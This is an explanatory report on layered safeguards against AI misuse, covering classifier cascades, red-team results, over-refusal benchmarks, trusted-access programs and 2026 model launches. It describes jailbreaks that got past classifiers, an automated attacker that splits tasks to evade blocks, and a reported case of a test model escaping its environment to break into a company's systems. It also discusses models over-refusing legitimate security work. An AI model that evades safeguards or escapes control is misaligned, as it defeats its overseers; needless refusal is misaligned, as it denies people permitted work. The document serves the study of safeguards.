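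Multiplying miss rates assumes that every layer checks every request and that any layer can block it. In a cascade like GuardChain, a request gets through as soon as an early stage confidently clears it, so the system misses at least as many attacks as that stage wrongly clears. A developer can reduce these misses by setting the early threshold low, as Anthropic does in its cascade, though the larger classifier must then check more requests. Widening GuardChain's band of uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 raised its score on new sources from 0.478 to 0.573.

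The best classifier also depends on where the developer will use it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published in May 2026, compared several kinds of detector on familiar data and three unfamiliar collections. Detectors based on small language models did best overall, but a simple word-frequency method was surprisingly competitive on a collection whose harmless prompts contained wording typical of attacks. No detector was best on every dataset, and the results also changed with the threshold. A miss rate from one test therefore doesn't reliably predict how a classifier, let alone a stack of them, will perform in a different product.

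### Taking a layer away

To find out what a layer contributes, researchers can remove it and attack what remains. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. One of the seven was a guard model, meaning a separate safety classifier with eight billion parameters. The others included a filter for unusual text, two probes that read the model's activations, and a system prompt encouraging refusal. An automated search then looked for prompts that would get harmful answers to 100 requests, and repeated the whole search three times:

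| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |
| All except the guard model | 57% |
| The best of those six alone | 65% |

Nearly all the protection came from the guard model. The other six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best of them alone, but worse than their separate results had suggested. In separate tests, 47% of the requests succeeded against all six, but the success rate was ten points higher when the six were combined. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

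The guard model's result depended on the attack. With a different search method, in which a language model rewrote the requests, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, even though this search tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A developer who had run only the original test would have greatly overestimated the protection from that one layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked whether the safeguards failed on the same harmful requests. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a similar correlation of 0.62, so those figures alone are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. When the researchers accounted for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards, the average association fell by 71%. Most of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered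 than others, as in the example of plain and disguised requests.

Layers can also change how other layers behave, which the formula doesn't account for. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. For instance, a system prompt changes how the model responds, which changes the activations that a probe measures. These effects may be much larger or smaller in a modern commercial system, since Vicuna is small and had weak safety training. But a developer can't rule them out by testing each safeguard separately.

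### Testing the whole system

Component tests are still useful because they usually require few resources and show engineers which part to fix. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards individually and in combination, because parts that work correctly alone can create new weaknesses together. Combined tests can also expose ordinary software faults, such as the programming error found in Anthropic's 2025 exercise.

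The better a system is, the more attempts it takes to measure its miss rate. Testers need about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed made 300 attempts on their full seven-layer system and could not tell whether it was better than the guard model alone. In Yang's study, the text patterns and all four language models all missed the same action in only 2 of 560 cases, too few to estimate the rate of shared misses precisely.

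These calculations also assume that the test attempts resemble real attacks, so developers use several kinds of tester. According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams know how the system works but may have the same blind spots as their colleagues. Outside red teams, whose job is to attack the system, bring expertise in subjects such as biosecurity. Developers may also give selected academics special access, or set a red team against a blue team that monitors and responds to the attacks. Bug bounties attract a wider range of testers.

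Test conditions matter as much as the number of hours. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, for example by raising request limits or providing the model's weights. This makes the estimate more cautious, but the developer must vet the testers more carefully. Thousands of hours without a serious breach are good evidence only if the testers were skilled and had a strong reason to succeed. Even then, someone outside the program may find what they missed, as happened with Anthropic's two-classifier cascade.

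Testers who can probe each layer separately get past the safeguards more often than they would if the layers failed independently, which gives developers a reason to reveal little about what triggered a block. Anthropic uses self-assessment for overnight review instead of instant blocking, which reflects the same concern. Attackers also keep developing new methods after a product's release, so the Frontier Model Forum includes continued monitoring among its testing methods.

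The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested Anthropic's safeguards, published a five-step process for evaluating safeguards in 2025. The developer specifies who it wants to stop and what it wants to stop them from doing, describes its safeguards, plans an evaluation, carries it out, and explains why the results show that the protection is sufficient.

### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

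A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains one based on the Institute's process, and three of the paper's researchers work there. In the example, an imaginary developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm by helping novices along one dangerous route. Novices are defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

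Experts first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers from the protected model, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constantly banning the testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. During the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds time to their score. Another team sets this added time by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts.

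The developer then estimates the harm expected in a year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the number of attempts per year.
- D is the average damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t.

The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. Safeguards affect the result by slowing the attacker down. If an attacker can make Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r ÷ Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r ÷ Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time spent getting around the safeguards.

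Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and each needs answers to 100 requests. An attacker who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success, and one who gives up earlier has none. At five requests a day, the unprotected model provides the answers in 20 days. Red-team tests show that the safeguards add half a day per request, bringing the total to 70 days. If 60% of attackers would spend 20 days but only 5% would spend 70, then:

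- the unprotected assistant leads to 10 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.6 successful attacks a year
- the protected assistant leads to 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05

If 0.02 attacks a year would succeed without any assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.03. Multiplying by D converts this into expected damage.

The time a layer adds to an attack is a more practical measure of its value than its miss rate. A classifier that makes attackers search for new wording and a ban that makes them open new accounts both delay them, so the developer can compare the two in days. The developer can also count the effect of a layer that rarely blocks anything by itself but makes the other layers slower to get around.

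The weakest inputs are those that testing the safeguards cannot measure, such as the share of attackers who would spend 70 days. If that share is 20% instead of 5%, the protected assistant leads to 0.2 successful attacks a year, four times as many, even though the red team's results are the same. Clymer and colleagues get such figures from surveys of experts and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious assumptions but warn that too much caution could lead to false alarms and unnecessary burdens on developers.

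The model also treats attempts as independent, but one published universal jailbreak could cut the extra time to almost nothing for everyone. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep red-teaming after release, look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is about to pass the limit. In their example simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. That result depends on the numbers they chose for illustration.

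The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to document their safeguards in a similar way. Anthropic, for example, published a report explaining why it considered the remaining risk from Claude 4 low enough and what it had to keep doing for the safeguards to stay effective. The method suits misuse that takes a long time and requires many answers. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm within days, a developer probably can't respond in time, and Clymer and colleagues don't solve that problem.

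## What do the layers cost legitimate users?

A classifier that is almost always right about requests can still be wrong about most of the ones it flags, because very few people ask a language model for help with serious harm. The legitimate users it flags get refusals or weaker answers. Some can have the safeguards loosened, but only if they hand over identity documents and let someone keep their conversations.

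### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, so it flags one harmless request in 2,000. It will flag

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 harmful requests
- 0.0005 × 9,999,900 = about 5,000 harmless requests

Only 95 of roughly 5,095 flags are correct, or 1.9%. The general formula is

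share of flags that are correct = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all requests that are harmful (the base rate), c is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate.

If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful instead of 100, about two-thirds of the same classifier's flags would be correct. With only 100 harmful requests, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Developers therefore can't reliably estimate how many flags are correct from the false-positive rate alone. They also need the base rate of harmful requests, which they rarely know.

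A second check on the flagged requests can greatly reduce the number of harmless requests flagged. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless requests remain, and 64% of the flags are correct. The second check will probably do worse in practice, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones that most resemble harmful requests.

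### What a stricter threshold buys

The developer can also change the classifier's threshold. The table continues the example, assuming that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width:

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
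| 0.01% | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 75 | 100 | 43% |

Moving from the second row to the first catches four more harmful requests but flags 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 11,000 false alarms per extra catch. Moving from the fourth row to the third adds only about 64 per extra catch. Whether 11,000 false alarms are worth one catch depends on the harm. They clearly aren't for spam, but a developer may reasonably think they are for a request that could help someone make a biological weapon.

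### How false alarms add up

If three layers each block 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

If all three block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1%. Overlap between layers is therefore good for legitimate users, though bad for security. A developer can also require two checks to flag a request before blocking it, as in a cascade, which reduces false alarms but lets through whatever either check misses. Layers can interact, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, so that the full system blocks harmless prompts that no single layer would block.

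False alarms are more likely to interrupt long tasks. An agent that sends 200 requests during a job, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, has a 9.5% chance of at least one interruption if the errors are independent.

False alarms usually aren't independent, because they fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, and an average rate can hide this. If all 5,000 false alarms in the example landed on 10,000 requests from security researchers, the classifier would block half of their requests and nobody else would notice a problem.

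### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that look harmful and counting the refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as those using words with two meanings ("How do I kill a Python process?") and questions about historical events. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Removing the system prompt reduced refusals sharply, so fine-tuning caused only some of them.

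People wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, which kept the test small. For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues automated the work. A language model rewrote toxic requests as harmless ones that still sounded toxic, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. *OR-Bench* contains 80,000 of these prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 toxic prompts as a check. Models that rejected more of the toxic prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too. *FalseReject* (2025) added 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, with training examples that teach a model to reason about the context of a request.

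Tests like these depend on someone deciding which prompts are harmless, and people disagree about the hard ones. They also measure the model's own refusals, so a high score doesn't show how often a separate classifier will block a prompt. Because the test prompts are deliberately difficult, a model that refuses 5% of them may refuse far fewer than 5% of ordinary requests.

Developers' own tests in 2026 are often narrower. OpenAI's biology test for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, covers a single subject and leaves out the separate classifiers. Anthropic also measures how often its safeguards intervene in real use. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September 2026 model announcement, reports that the cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often in an average Claude Code session than with Fable 5.

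Part of that improvement came from a rule change rather than better accuracy. Anthropic now lets people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so some requests that were once correctly blocked are now allowed. A benchmark with fixed labels wouldn't reflect this change, and counting interventions doesn't separate its effect from that of a better classifier.

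### Delay, computing and lost usefulness

Each layer has different costs:

| Layer | Delay | Computing | What a legitimate user can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | None on each request | Almost none, but investigations and appeals take staff time | The whole account, after a mistaken ban |
| Fine-tuning | None, unless the model reasons about its rules before answering | Mostly a one-time training cost | Full answers, in every product built on the model |
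| System prompt | The time to read extra text | Extra tokens on every request | Help with anything outside the product's purpose |
| Prompt screening | Usually slight; longer if the answer has to wait for a check | About 1% in Anthropic's latest design, down from 24% in 2025 | The answer, or the stronger model's version of it |

Caching stores the computations for text the model has already read, which makes a long system prompt much cheaper to reuse. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million new input tokens, $0.25 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A 5,000-token system prompt therefore costs 5 cents to read the first time and an eighth of a cent from the cache. A 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents, so without caching the system prompt would cost twice as much as the answer.

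Lost usefulness is harder to measure, but Anthropic published a direct comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has the looser ones and is open only to vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about five points, even though weaker Claude models took over the tasks that the safeguards interrupted. Some of the gap may be chance, and a benchmark with many security tasks would overstate the loss for someone who mostly builds websites.

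On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. A fallback model can take over a question in a chat without much trouble, but an interruption halfway through a long task may waste all the work already done.

### The security profession's complaint

Security analysts have particular reason to object to these safeguards because they often need help when a delay does the most damage. Bianco (2026) makes this argument in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. The term refers to the friction that arises when safeguards built for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. For example, a model may refuse to make scrambled malware readable or to explain how a working exploit operates. The analyst then has to do the work by hand while the intruder is still in the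 network.

Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud-hosted model, which refused the forensic request. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco points out that Hugging Face already worked with open models, and that most companies could not have switched so quickly.

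Bianco argues that attackers face no such penalty, because they can download a model that rarely refuses or remove the refusals from another. State-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after companies banned the groups. He thinks accepting refusals was worthwhile for defenders when commercial models were far ahead, but that open models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback model ready or use one that won't refuse at all.

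The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can obstruct an urgent defense, but not how often this happens, and Bianco gives no refusal rates. His argument also depends on how good the open models are. If they are nearly as good as Fable, the safeguards deny attackers very little, and defenders lose little by switching to them. If Fable is well ahead, defenders lose more from a refusal, but so would attackers who had to use another model.

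Attackers still seem to want the commercial models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organizations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Safeguards didn't keep that attacker out, but the case is evidence against the idea that attackers have no use for guarded models.

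### The developers' case for blocking broadly

The developers' argument starts from the threshold example, where a false alarm wastes someone's time but a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic blocked biology so broadly at launch because it found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

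In biology, too, many tasks are physically the same whether their purpose is harmless or harmful. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such programs employ real scientists who can describe their work as ordinary research, so expertise is weak evidence of good intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development.

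This argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. In the table, a false alarm counted as an annoyance, but network defenders often need an answer quickly, so a false alarm can itself cause harm. If one in a thousand false alarms let an intrusion continue another day, the best threshold for a cyber classifier would be considerably looser.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, offered academic labs credits and cheaper plans but kept biologists and chemists on its Opus-class models, so the scientists most likely to benefit from Fable's skill in biology could not use it for their work.

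### Trusted access

Through trusted access, the developer learns who the user is and what work they do, which it can't establish from a prompt. Anthropic was already exempting some users from its weapons classifiers in May 2025. It vetted them by hand, looking at whether the organization was legitimate and complied with company policies, and how well it protected its systems.

The current programs are much larger and more formal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

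| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
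| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual applicant needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show evidence such as a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Smaller firms without these can submit alternatives such as a redacted test report or a client reference.

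Applicants must also protect their accounts, because an account with looser safeguards is worth more to a thief. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. Red Team customers also need background checks and company-controlled devices.

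Approval covers work on the customer's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval for each service, and can't yet offer a product in which clients prompt the model themselves. Some permitted work is still blocked. Anthropic also prohibits certain activities, such as denial-of-service attacks, in every tier, and can withdraw access at any time.

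The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government so that life scientists could use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and drug development while the safeguards for other subjects stayed in place. When the company announced Mythos 5.1, only some US organizations had access to it.

OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak, which has a Blue tier and a less restricted Red tier. Individuals need a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes a government ID. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access.

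The process can go wrong for honest applicants. After its own technical error during verification, OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Organizations may also take on legal risk. If someone uses a customer's approved credentials in breach of the program's terms, those terms require the customer to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, without the usual limits on the customer's liability.

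Users have also objected to identity checks. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports complaints in June 2026 after Anthropic's privacy policy named Persona as the provider of its checks. The data can include an image of the person's identity document, with its number and their date of birth. A user who only wants help with a lab protocol may be reluctant to share this.

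Trusted access answers much of Bianco's complaint, but only for people who enroll before they need it. A two-day wait is far too long for a security team that is already under attack. The programs also leave out legitimate users who can't qualify. Anthropic's cyber program excludes users on the free plan, and OpenAI's excludes anyone under 18 and users in some regions. Verification also doesn't stop every attacker. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the requirements won't prevent all misuse and that OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to reduce the remaining risk.

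### What customers give up in privacy

Many banks, hospitals and law firms use language models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider analyzes each prompt and answer and then discards them. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under this arrangement, and makes exceptions for legal requirements and misuse.

Nobody can look back for misuse spread over many requests once the text of those requests has been deleted. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic, it changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because the company already stored their conversations.

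Businesses objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, which made it hard for them to use the best models with sensitive information, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. When another company holds their data, businesses may have to notify clients, rewrite contracts and pass another audit. Some must also follow rules on who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers would not qualify.

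Anthropic's solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on September 1 and, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports, opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic keeps no copy once the data is there.
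2. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen a login.
3. When the systems find a likely problem, they create an alert called a Safety Case. (This has nothing to do with the safety cases that developers write to justify a release.) Pogorelec notes that the alert contains neither prompts nor answers.
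4. The customer's security team looks up the flagged conversations in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't train models or classifiers on them. On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's own service for Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves the provider's systems. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, its own system for monitoring zero-retention customers. OpenAI requires it for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, its specialized security model, with zero retention.

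Anthropic doesn't charge for the monitoring, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. They also take on the human review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If serious misuse is as rare among these customers as in the example of 10 million requests, most of those alerts will be false alarms.

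The arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim. A bank has good reason to investigate if someone has stolen an employee's login, or if one of its own agents has broken into an internal database. The arrangement is weaker when the people misusing the model control the customer's account, since they would be reviewing the alerts about themselves. Anthropic would still know that its system had raised an alert, but it would have to judge their explanation without reading the conversations.

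For now, Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the Cyber Verification Program unless their organization already has an exemption. It plans to let eligible organizations use their own storage once the new system leaves beta. Until then, an independent researcher who wants fewer refusals has to let Anthropic keep a record of their work, which may include details of unfixed vulnerabilities.

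## How were the layers combined for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model. OpenAI relied more on training the model itself to resist misuse, and added a monitor that can stop a task partway through. Anthropic revised its design several times in three months, after complaints from users, a report from Amazon and an order from the US government.

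### One model, released twice

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies that protect important software, through Project Glasswing, because it thought its safeguards were too weak for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public model of the same class followed less than three months later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch and doubled the number of people working on the problem.

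On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cyber safeguards lifted. Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to everyone, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. That figure includes both correct fallbacks and false alarms, so it isn't an error rate.

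Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives scores that show how much skill the fallback withholds:

| Cyber test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Progress toward taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Writing a working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw someone has already described, but far worse at turning a flaw into an attack. The fallback therefore mainly limits the help users can get with building attacks.

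In a test where nobody tried to disguise what they were doing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. The first steps of such a task probably look like ordinary debugging, so the classifiers may need many turns to detect its purpose.

The response to a flagged request also depends on the product. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically. For operators who connect their software directly to the model, the system by default blocks the request and returns the category of the refusal. To get an answer from another model, the operator has to either write code to try one or opt in to Anthropic's fallback. If the operator does neither, users will see an error where the Claude app would have given them an answer.

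The new classifiers do little outside their own subjects. Anthropic tested the models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 avoided giving harmful help for 97.09% of requests and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, for 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the Claude app's system prompt raised Fable 5's rate to 98.51%, cutting harmful responses by about half. The prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%.

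### Four categories of security work

Anthropic doesn't intend Fable 5 to refuse everything related to security. After the model returned to service in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers learn to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, removing stolen data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
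| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

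Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly test whether they can evade their own antivirus software. Anthropic blocks help with this because it thinks attackers gain far more from it than defenders. In the high-risk category, legitimate work differs from crime only in who is doing it and whether they are authorized.

The rule on finding vulnerabilities depends partly on other companies' models. Under the July categories, Fable 5 could look for a flaw that widely available models would also find, but not for one that only it could find. The same request could therefore move from high risk to low risk when a competitor released a better model. It is also hard to judge how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, which is a good reason to block requests broadly.

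Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, and the margin overlaps heavily with the low-risk category. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, high-risk requests start at 60, and a certain jailbreak lowers any request's score by 25. If the classifier blocks at 60, a request for an exploit that would normally score 80 gets through with a score of 55. If it blocks at 30, it still catches that request. The jailbreak then works only for requests that would normally score below 55, none of which are high-risk. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users whose requests score between 30 and 60.

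Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only the probably harmless requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

### How the safeguards held up before launch

Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It gave testers tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, such as writing ransomware or exploiting a flaw, so that if the model failed, the likely cause would be the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

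A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler, more dual-use tasks. A private competition drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. However, the public contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and no participant in either contest could fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

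Anthropic built an automated attacker that could rewind and could split each short task into smaller pieces. It had up to 400 turns to get a model through each task. It completed 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

Skilled human testers made faster progress. Within a few hours, a team from the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. The team was still working when Anthropic released the model. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite Fable-style safeguards, after spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version.

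These results fit Anthropic's stated expectation fairly well. The safeguards slowed attacks, and the company was counting on using that time to monitor accounts and make quick repairs. The thousand hours of public attempts are weaker evidence than the number suggests, since experts achieved more in a few days.

### The hidden limits on AI development

The first version of the system card also described a safeguard for a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, including work such as building pre-training systems or designing AI chips. Under this safeguard, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Unlike the other safeguards, this one would not switch to another model or notify the user.

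Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day. It named three methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations while it writes. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is the steering vector, the next layer receives h + αv, where α sets the strength. A suitable v can push the answers in a chosen direction without any change to the weights.
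- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone. A developer can load these weights for some requests and not for others.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. These figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If these organizations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, the safeguard would have degraded about 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

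Anthropic wanted to limit this work because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written rule does little to stop companies that are willing to break it. Keeping the limit secret also had a practical advantage, because someone who gets a mediocre answer may not suspect a safeguard, and so may not try to get around it.

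Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and thought the justification, which involved AI systems improving themselves, was close to science fiction. He believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions of this kind before. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the decision a serious mistake and described a massive negative reaction.

The critics had the better argument. A researcher who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may build weeks of work on it, whereas one who sees a fallback notice can use another model or complain. Anthropic would also have lost a main source of information about false positives, because users can't report errors they can't see. Since nobody could tell whether they were in the 0.03%, every customer who got a poor answer on a related subject would have had a reason to suspect the company. Secret review of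 conversations, as in Anthropic's overnight self-assessment, doesn't have this last problem because it doesn't change the answers.

Anthropic backed down on the secrecy within 48 hours but kept the restriction on frontier AI development. The revised card of June 11 describes a visible fallback to an Opus model, like the one for the other subjects.

### Nineteen days offline

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

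According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

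Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed routine defensive work. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was minor, but the comparison with other models is the right test, because an attacker gains almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 to do something a freely available model can also do.

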